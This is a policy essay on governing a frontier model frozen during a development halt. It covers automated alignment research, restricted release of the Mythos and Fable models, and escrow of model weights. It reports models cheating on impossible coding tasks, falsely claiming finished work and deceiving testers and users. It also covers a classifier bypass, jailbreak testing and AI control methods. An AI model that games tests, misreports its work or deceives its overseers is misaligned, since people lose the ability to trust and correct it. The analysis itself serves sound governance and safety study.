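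### Whether the triggering model has to do it

Opus 4.8 was repairing much weaker models, whereas a developer in a halt would want to repair its strongest. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished checkpoint of Opus 4.8 to repair. The checkpoint had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training, and Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 156 against 158. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had brought the checkpoint to 65% on an alignment audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best training set had only about 2,400 examples.

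Supporters of a broad exemption can cite this as evidence that AI can help align frontier models. It is weaker evidence for letting the triggering model do the work, because a slightly less capable model did useful work on a stronger one. The invented developer could likewise have its previous model study the new one. A two-point gap is little evidence of what a much weaker predecessor could do, so the developer might still argue that it needs the triggering model. It should have to try the older model first, then make that argument for a particular project.

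### The argument against relying on automated alignment research

Scher and colleagues discuss automated alignment research because some people think it would make a short halt sufficient. They give two reasons for doubt:

1. Aligning superintelligence looks difficult, so the first AI systems with broadly human-level abilities may not manage it quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them increases the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned system.
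2. The plan works only if those early systems are aligned and trying to help, or if people can get useful work out of misaligned ones while keeping them under control. Scher and colleagues think each of these is unlikely on its face, and that it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either.

They concede that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble given the stakes.

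*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes another problem, which would arise even if the AI had no hidden aims. Some research tasks have answers that experts can check, such as whether a proof is valid. Others depend on judgments that people systematically get wrong, such as whether a model that is honest in a laboratory test will be honest in use. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. This is less of a problem for capabilities research, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become better at a skill such as mathematics.

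Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people would combine the results. Suppose a model produces ten studies of whether its successor is safe, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous successor. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same assumptions.

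Current models already give some reason for this concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

Defenders of automated research can reply that much useful work doesn't require trusting the automated researcher. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks could measure for this reason. If a model proposes a way to reduce sycophancy, people can train another model with it and measure the results. They can also use control methods, which limit what an untrusted model can access and check what it does. This reply is strongest for well-defined problems and weak for the judgment that Bowkis and colleagues care about most, whether a successor is safe overall. Chen and colleagues also admit that their automated researchers weren't trying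 hard to avoid detection.

A halt addresses part of the first argument. While the model stays frozen, nobody is taking the extra risk of building a more capable researcher, and the halt can continue if this one is not good enough. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might end a halt only when alignment researchers had a record of success over several years. Researchers would have to build that record during the halt. AI could help them, but the record would still take several years.

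The two arguments show that nobody should set the length of a halt on the assumption that AI will solve alignment in time, but not that AI should do no safety research during the halt. But Scher and colleagues' second argument is much harder to answer if the model triggered the halt by deceiving its testers, because the testers then have direct evidence that it isn't aligned. It would be strange to use such a model to research its own honesty. A model that scored too high on a biology test but otherwise behaved well would be a more reasonable choice.

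In either case, the developer shouldn't use the triggering model's own research as grounds for lifting the halt until people have reproduced it without that model's help. The developer wants the halt to end, so it has a reason to accept favourable results too easily.

### Safety work that makes models more useful

Many safety methods also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide training, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it became a standard part of making chatbots useful. Customers also complain about several of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied. A law firm, for example, would pay more for a model that didn't invent claims about its documents.

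Safety and capability research overlap most in work on reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI considers improving reward models a core alignment technique, because better ones can detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. But a reward model that can detect faked success is usually also more accurate at identifying real success, so the model being trained learns more from the next training run.

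Developers can also apply the findings directly to the next model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. If staff find out why GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users, its successor should be more honest, which would remove one of the obstacles that stopped OpenAI from releasing a more capable model.

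A developer that may use its best model only for safety research therefore has a reason to describe as much work as possible as safety research, and often it could do so without lying. For example, the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' system could search for ways to make models more capable if somebody replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or mathematics. The system's capability check rejects a method that makes the target model less able, but not one that makes it more able. Reviewers of an exempt project would need to look for both losses and gains in capability.

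### The pause on gain-of-function research

Biologists have had to make a similar distinction. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger ability, such as a virus's ability to spread more easily. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals through the respiratory route. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

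The policy exempted the testing of naturally occurring viruses, unless researchers could reasonably expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended the pause in December 2017, its director, Francis Collins, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects. The NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

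The first exemption depended on the result researchers could expect rather than on their purpose. That was sensible, because almost everyone in the field could honestly claim to be working for public health. Some virologists, for example, wanted to adapt the MERS virus to mice so they could test treatments. Training a copy of a frozen model to be honest raises much the same difficulty, because it also means altering the copy for a protective purpose.

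The second exemption let nearly half of the stopped projects resume. We can't tell from the totals alone whether the original pause was too broad and officials corrected it case by case, or whether they granted exceptions too easily. The NIH also funded the research it was judging. An AI developer judging its own projects would have a stronger conflict of interest, because it would profit from the results, and no outside funder could stop it by withholding money.

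### Sorting six projects

Projects on a frozen model can be judged the same way, by their likely results. The table sorts six projects that a developer might call safety research. The final column gives a suggested rule for each during a halt.

| Project | Does it change weights? | Computation | Who would see the results? | Does the output raise capability? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing internal activations for signs of deception | No, apart from those of a small separate classifier | Low | Safety staff and outside researchers | Very little | Yes |
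| Finding the limits of a dangerous skill | No | Moderate, mostly inference | Vetted testers and officials | Somewhat, since better prompts and tools make the model more effective | Yes, in isolation and with the methods kept confidential |
| Training a copy not to deceive | Yes, in the copy | Low to moderate | Safety staff, and training staff later | Possibly | Yes, if reviewers check for gains in ability and staff then seal or delete the copy |
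| Training a reward model to detect cheating | Not the frozen model's, but it helps to change other models' weights | Moderate | Training staff, if they are to use it | Probably | For monitoring only |
| Making reinforcement learning more stable | Yes, over many runs | High at full scale | Training staff | Yes | No |
| Using the frozen model as an automated safety researcher | Not its own, but it trains other models | Low per experiment, possibly high in total | Safety staff, after review | Depends on what it is asked to improve | Case by case, after trying an older model |

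The work on stability shows why a safety label isn't enough to justify an exemption. More stable training lets the developer run reinforcement learning for longer and get more from each run, so the main result is a better way to build the next model, even though the developer could reasonably argue that unstable training produces erratic models. The reward model can be useful during the halt without helping to build the next model, if staff use it only to flag suspicious behaviour.

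A limit on computation would help with full-scale training runs, but it would do a poor job of separating small safety projects from small capabilities projects. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so each half-hour run in Chen and colleagues' experiment took at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. All 1,601 attempts together would have taken at most about 3 × 10²¹, not counting the computation used by the automated researchers themselves. A limit high enough to allow that experiment would also have allowed many important advances in capability.

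Reviewers would therefore have to read the research plans. Scher's list of measures includes registering plans in advance and reviewing results before publication. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly divides restricted research into a prohibited class and a controlled class that officials monitor. For a frozen model, the plan could state which weights would change, how much computation the project would use, who would receive the results and how the researchers expected the work to affect capability. Checking that staff followed the plan would be harder than reviewing it.

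If safety staff learn why a model deceives people, the training team is best placed to prevent it next time, and other developers may need the same information. But sharing it also spreads whatever it reveals about building stronger models. A reasonable compromise would be to release urgent security fixes and warnings immediately and hold back training methods until the halt ends. If reviewers can't tell which category a result belongs to, they should hold it back.

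## Could the model be released to selected customers or governments?

Safety researchers aren't the only outsiders who could make good use of a frozen model. A bank might want it to look for flaws in its payment software, and a government might want it for the same work or for spying. Serving them requires only inference, so it wouldn't break a rule that freezes the weights. Restricted deployment has four main forms:

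- The developer picks the organisations that may use the model.
- Anyone can apply, but the developer admits only those it has vetted, such as security teams that do defensive work.
- Everyone can use the model, but the developer blocks certain topics and a weaker model answers questions about them.
- Only government agencies can use the model.

Anthropic tried the first three with its Mythos models between April and October 2026. No halt was in force, but like the hypothetical developer, Anthropic had a finished model that it considered too dangerous to sell openly.

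### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) describes a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

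Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage and did not plan to release the model generally. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before other developers had similar models, which it later predicted they would have within 6 to 12 months.

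That prediction comes from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), which announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The post also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

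### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, have the same weights. Anthropic said in its 9 June launch announcement that they differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a blocked topic, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

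Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four kinds of request that set off the new classifiers:

- Cybersecurity. The block covers attacks and also much legitimate work, such as looking for flaws in one's own code. Anthropic lifted it for the Glasswing partners.
- Biology and chemistry. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough. It planned to lift the wider block for a small number of approved researchers.
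- Distillation, when the requests look like an attempt to collect training data for a competing model.
- Frontier AI development, such as building the systems that run large training runs or designing AI chips.

At launch, Anthropic hid the restriction on AI development. The model would answer less helpfully without the user knowing. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and within two days made this restriction visible like the others. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

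Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed nearly the opposite rule (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He said the developer with the best model should not use it to work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that, by definition, this would keep the frontier from advancing. However, a rival close behind could use the model to overtake the developer. Howard still identified the gap that matters in a halt, which is that restricting customers doesn't restrict the developer. Anthropic's block stopped customers from using Fable 5 to build frontier AI, but its own staff had already used the underlying model extensively before the launch.

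### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the model. The order took effect at once and covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

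The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

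By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. A halt on all training would have forbidden training this classifier, even though doing so didn't change the main model's weights. If a halt allows restricted deployment, it should also allow developers to train the safeguards.

The government let American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but the public did not regain access to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, until 1 July. That sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.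 A developer planning a restricted release during a halt would do better to set up such checks before giving any customer access.

### Would defenders use the time?

OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with hacking skills partly to give defenders time to repair flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

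That turned out to be slow. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and only 97 had confirmed patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all findings. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the earlier data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. These counts may also miss repairs that partners made to their own private software. Still, if the two counts are comparable, confirmed fixes rose only from 97 to 202 in over three months. Giving the model to more people who look for flaws would mostly lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws. Giving it to people who write and check patches would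 help more, and Anthropic has moved in this direction. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching.

A halt would also affect how urgently defenders need access. Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected rivals to catch up within a year. If the halt binds those rivals too, the developer can give access to a few organisations at a time, no faster than they can make repairs. Otherwise, defenders still have to make those repairs before rivals catch up.

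### What outsiders learn, and what the developer earns

People outside the company sometimes find problems that its own testers missed. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, after a brief test of Fable 5. Participants in Anthropic's external bug bounty, which paid people to look for one, had found none in over 1,000 hours.

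But the institute had access as a tester, and a developer can arrange that without selling the model. Public release adds less than it seems to, because when someone asks Fable 5 to attack a server, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The person learns something about the classifiers but very little about the model's dangerous skill. Customers also can't examine the model's activations. A safety research exemption that includes outsiders would achieve most of what supporters of this argument want.

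Revenue is a stronger argument. Suppose each month of the halt costs the invented developer $300 million because its next model is late. If restricted sales bring in $200 million a month after expenses, the halt costs it only $100 million a month, and it has less reason to try to avoid complying. But if sales bring in $400 million, it gains $100 million a month by crossing the limit, while competitors that stopped just short of it have nothing new to sell.

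Officials could cap the price at the cost of running the model, but the developer would then lose the income that made the halt bearable. A cap between that cost and the market price would be better, although officials would have to rely on the developer's cost figures to set it. They would also have to set it in advance, since developers that expect to profit from a halt might train towards the trigger on purpose.

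### Misuse and distillation

A restricted release depends on its safeguards for as long as it lasts, and a safeguard failure involving biology could be extremely serious. In one exercise in the system card, six pairs of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. In 16 hours they produced plans that expert graders thought would otherwise have taken 72.5 working days on average. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs that had one.

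Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but was much less sure of this than for earlier models. It also thought that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological skills without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Keeping the weights in sealed storage off the network would make theft harder, but a developer that serves customers has to keep them on running machines. These may be in several companies' data centres, as Glasswing partners could also reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

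Customers can also acquire some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Collecting the answers is cheap. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $10,000. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to distil its models. If its classifier flags such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the customer's model is trained on a weaker model's answers.

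Such attempts are hard to recognise because a request to solve an equation looks the same whether it comes from a pupil or from a company building a training set. Only the pattern over many requests reveals the difference, and a careful company would spread its requests over many accounts to obscure it. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks, but its launch announcement gives no figure for how many attempts the classifier catches.

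Distillation does more damage during a halt than at other times. Normally, a copied model soon falls behind the next release. During a halt there is no next release, so a developer outside the agreement could spend months catching up. Anthropic could closely monitor the roughly 50 organisations that had Mythos Preview in April. Monitoring Fable 5's users would have been much harder, because Anthropic says it had deployed that model to hundreds of millions of people.

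### How access widened

Access to the Mythos models widened at every step except the June suspension.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5 with some topics blocked; Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 |
| August | Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product, which began to use Mythos 5 |
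| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and other models |

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* covers the August step. The price per million output tokens also fell, from $125 for Mythos Preview once the free credits were used up to $40 for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic took less than three months to go from giving a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

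There were good reasons to widen access. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools to defend themselves. When access is limited to a short list, AI companies also help to decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes, and a hospital left off the list has a fair complaint.

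However, these reasons would be just as good in every month of a halt, and the developer earns more each time it accepts them. Access doesn't inevitably widen, since Anthropic did pause general releases of new frontier models in November. Still, an agreement that permits restricted release should state in advance who may use the model, and someone other than the developer should approve any new users.

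### Government and military use

Governments would be customers for the model and also parties to any international halt. The US government already has access to Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Officials might test a model that had triggered a halt, or use it to protect their own networks or break into other countries' networks.

A limited release is easiest to justify for testing, because testing takes only a small team and governments need the results to decide whether to continue the halt. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

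Defence and attack are much harder to separate, because both begin with finding flaws. Suppose two rival countries agree to a halt, and the triggering model belongs to a company in the first. If the first country exempts its military and intelligence agencies, they will have a better tool for breaking into the second country's networks, and the halt will bar the second from training an equal one. The second country's inspectors would be unlikely to get into a classified data centre to check that the agencies use the model only for defence, or that they aren't using it to design a successor. The second country could claim the same exemption, but this would be worth little until it had trained such a model itself, so it would have good reason to leave the halt.

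Offering the second country access as a customer probably wouldn't help. In June the US government cut off foreign users without notice and then let American organisations back first. The Glasswing partners abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls on Fable 5 ended. A country that saw this happen to its power or water companies would want a model of its own.

Governments may nevertheless refuse to join a halt without an exemption. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that advanced AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and wants democracies to build classified computing capacity and AI-led cyberdefences together. A government that shares his view of AI's importance won't give up its best model while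 a rival might be hiding one. Lawmakers usually grant exemptions for national security. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrower exemption. Each country may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents for research, medical and protective purposes, but must declare its facilities and accept inspections. A halt could likewise allow the model to be used for a list of defensive tasks. But inspectors would find it much harder to show that nobody had asked a model to plan an attack than to weigh a chemical.

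Giving defenders from every member country equal access through a shared facility might work better, provided they reported each flaw to the people who could fix it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the best place for large cybersecurity projects, although it had in mind companies and governments that already cooperate. Intelligence agencies would probably object, because they can't exploit a flaw once it's fixed.

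Government-only use also raises a domestic problem. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Under that proposal, if only officials had access to the triggering model, they could not use it in such cases.

An exemption for testing seems worth including in any halt. An open-ended military exemption would probably wreck an agreement between rivals. It would do less harm to a halt that one country imposes on its own companies, since other countries have promised nothing in return.

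### Which triggers leave room for release

| What set off the halt | Room for restricted release |
|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Considerable. Vetted defenders can use the model, and others can have it if the blocks hold |
| Biological weapons knowledge | Some. The developer can block the subject for the public and admit a few supervised researchers |
| Ability to automate AI research | Some, for unrelated work, if the developer blocks AI research and stops its own staff from doing it with the model |
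| Deception or exceeding instructions | None until the developer has fixed the fault and outsiders have tested the repair |
| A limit on general capability | None until testers know which abilities are dangerous |

Release is more restricted for models with dangerous biology capabilities than for those that can hack, because software makers can send out a patch, while nothing as quick protects people from a new virus. Amodei similarly writes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology.

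Anthropic's existing block would be too narrow for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic designed it to leave the vast majority of AI development unaffected, so a customer could probably still use the model to produce training data or analyse small experiments. A wider block would also stop many ordinary programming requests, and a developer might decide that the restricted model wasn't worth selling.

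Filtering users' requests does little about a model that deceives people, because it can do so even during a harmless task. Release also puts such a model in more places where it can do damage. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it added to its assessment the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It still rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. Anthropic raised the rating to low for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models would behave.

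## Could an outside custodian hold the weights?

A developer that seals its own model can unseal it whenever it likes. Escrow is meant to remove that option by putting a third party, the custodian, in control. It usually works because the thing in custody can only be in one place. If a solicitor holds a house buyer's deposit, the buyer can't spend it. But *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, points out that a model's weights amount to a single computer file. A developer can hand over a copy and keep the original.

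Escrow for weights can take four forms. The table assumes that the developer hasn't kept a copy.

| What the custodian holds | Who must agree before anyone can run the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The only copy | The custodian | The custodian could use the model itself |
| An encrypted copy, with the key held elsewhere | The custodian and the key holder | If either one disappears, so does the model |
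| One share of the key | Enough holders to rebuild the key | Nothing controls the weights once the holders have unlocked them |
| The only machines that can run the model | The custodian and whoever approves each use | Everything depends on the security of the machines |

These forms can be combined. For example, five governments could share the key to a file that only one guarded data centre can run.

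### Splitting a key among five parties

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without the key, which is a long secret number. Suppose five parties want any three of them to be able to unlock the weights. They could proceed as follows:

1. A computer that all five have inspected chooses a random key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It turns the key into five shares and gives one to each party.
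3. It erases the key and the unencrypted weights.
4. To unlock the weights later, three parties enter their shares into a machine that rebuilds the key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do step 2 in 1979. It uses the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Suppose the key is 7. The computer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

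The five shares are f(1) to f(5), which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. The holders of 12 and 21 know only that the key equals the third share minus 27. A real key has up to 78 digits, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. Any two shares are then equally consistent with every possible key, so two holders learn nothing about the key.

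The holders for the invented developer's model might be the American government, the Chinese government, the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a third country that both governments accept, and the developer. It takes three refusals to keep the file locked, so no single holder has a veto. Even the United States and China together couldn't stop the other three from opening it, and they would hardly accept that. The parties could give each country a veto by encrypting the file a second time with a key that needs both countries' shares. But if either country lost its share or left the agreement, nobody could open the file again.

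The opposite danger is collusion, because the developer, its own government and a friendly third country could rebuild the key in private. Requiring four shares instead of three would make this harder, but then two holders could block any release. Storing the encrypted file with somebody who holds no share and releases it only after a recorded vote would help, since the key is useless without the file.

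Splitting the key protects the weights only until the holders unlock them. The machine then holds an unencrypted copy that its operator could steal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses ways to keep several parties involved while the model runs. Each could hold a different part of the model's parameters, or they could use cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data. The cryptographic methods are far slower than ordinary inference, so for now it matters a great deal who runs the machine.

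### Who has proposed international custody

The closest published proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He suggests that a group of democracies, led by the United States, build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give parts to each of nine founding members. Two-thirds of the members would have to agree before the weights could be unlocked. Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. MacAskill wants these measures mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

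It is hard to match a cryptographic lock to a political agreement. Under the agreement, releasing the weights would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could refuse to approve a release, but any six of the other eight founding members could still unlock the file without it.

The proposal grew out of Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned a satellite network, and its members shared all the technical information. A comment in a forum discussion of the same title suggests that an AI project could share less by giving founders only encrypted chunks of the weights.

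Other proposals would split control over computation instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Jia, 2026) reports that Haydn Belfield proposes requiring cryptographic approval from every party before a large training run starts. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that operate only under licences approved by all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Parties to a halt could adapt either scheme to control who runs a frozen model.

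None of these sources covers a company's model that has triggered a halt. In MacAskill's project, the weights would belong to the project from the start. After a halt, a company that had just spent heavily on training would have to give up its weights, or a government would have to take them.

### Hosted access and a limit on output

With hosted access, the weights stay on the custodian's machines and researchers query the model remotely. The custodian checks each request against an approved project, runs the model and returns the answer. This would allow safety research on the model without giving anyone else a copy.

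*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial of something similar. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, hosted an Anthropic model and a British government test set on biology in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even its operator should be unable to inspect. Anthropic couldn't see the questions and the government testers couldn't see the weights, but each side could approve or reject every computation. The evaluation itself took less than two hours. The set-up would need more work to handle the largest models.

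The custodian can also limit how much data leaves the machines. Copying out a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model would take 1,000 days if transfers were capped at one gigabyte a day. A thief could cut this to 250 days by storing each 16-bit weight in 4 bits, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality, but that is still longer than a six-month halt. The cap has to apply to the total across all connections, and it should be built into the wiring so that someone who breaks into the software can't raise it.

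The same cap does much less to prevent distillation. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to extract 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token.

| Daily cap on output | Time for one terabyte of weights to leave | Time for 100,000 long answers to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 2 hours |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 19 hours |
| 100 megabytes | 27 years | 8 days |
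| 10 megabytes | 274 years | 80 days |

So a cap that protects the weights for nearly three years would let out a useful training set in less than a day. The custodian would need a tighter cap or a separate limit for each project, along with checks on who receives the answers.

A tight cap on how much data can leave the custodian would hinder research on the model's internal workings. If a large model produces 16,000 numbers at each of 100 layers for every token, its activations take up about 3.2 megabytes per token. A gigabyte would hold the activations for about 300 tokens, which is less than a page of text. Researchers would have to run their analysis on the custodian's machines and take away only the results. That should often be enough, since a simple probe for deception in one layer would be only about 32 kilobytes.

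Scher and Thiergart discuss a related limit for a different purpose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of prompts and answers, but not the much larger amounts of data needed for training across several sites. They think engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing technology. A custodian could use the same slow connection to slow the theft of weights and to keep its chips out of a larger training run.

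### Whether the hardware is ready

Commercial products are starting to enforce custody with hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Weight Custody Manifest, a standard released in September 2026 by OPAQUE, a company that sells isolated computing environments. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves cryptographically that it meets conditions approved by the model's builder. For escrow, the custodian would have to set those conditions, because the purpose is to restrain the builder.

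The standard is still a preview for developers. Its 91 public tests check the logic using synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip, although OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real H100. If an attacker has physically extracted a chip's secret key, the system can't tell the attacker's signature from a genuine one, which is a serious weakness if the custodian's host is a government with its own laboratory.

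In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for purpose-built hardware that can withstand such attackers. Their "secure weight module" would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case, with no general-purpose software and only a narrow interface for inference. To make copying harder, the interface could hide the model's reasoning, add noise or return only the most likely next words. They think the complete device is several years from production and that preventing distillation through its outputs is an open problem. They also warn that someone must decide early who generates, holds and changes the keys.

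Until such hardware exists, protecting the weights from a determined state would depend on guards, cameras and inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready, but both sides would have to accept inspectors in the building.

### The uranium bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs an international reserve of a sensitive material. Its bank in Kazakhstan holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of fuel for nuclear power stations. The White House's *International Atomic Energy Agency Low Enriched Uranium Bank* presents the bank as an alternative for countries that might otherwise build their own enrichment plants.

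The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan hosts it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. Kazakh law governs safety and security, and the bank must also meet the agency's standards. A country can ask for uranium only if its supply has been disrupted and it can't buy fuel elsewhere. The agency's director-general then decides whether the request meets criteria that its board has approved, according to IAEA (2017). The country must also comply with a comprehensive inspection agreement, and it may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's consent, according to AsiaNews (2015).

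Two features of the uranium bank would suit a custodian of weights. Different parties own and host it, so neither has complete control, and the board set the criteria for releasing uranium before anyone asked for it. Hosted access could also do for AI what the bank does for enrichment, by giving countries that stop training their own models limited use of a shared one.

But weights can be copied, so whoever hands them over can also keep them, which Kazakhstan can't do with uranium. Inspectors can weigh the uranium, but they can't tell from a file in a vault whether copies exist elsewhere. The bank can release ten tonnes and still control the other eighty, while a custodian that releases the weights once loses control of the whole model. Low-enriched uranium would also need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb, whereas the model that triggered the halt is ready to run.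 And the bank exists to guarantee supply, but a custodian would mostly have to refuse access during a halt.

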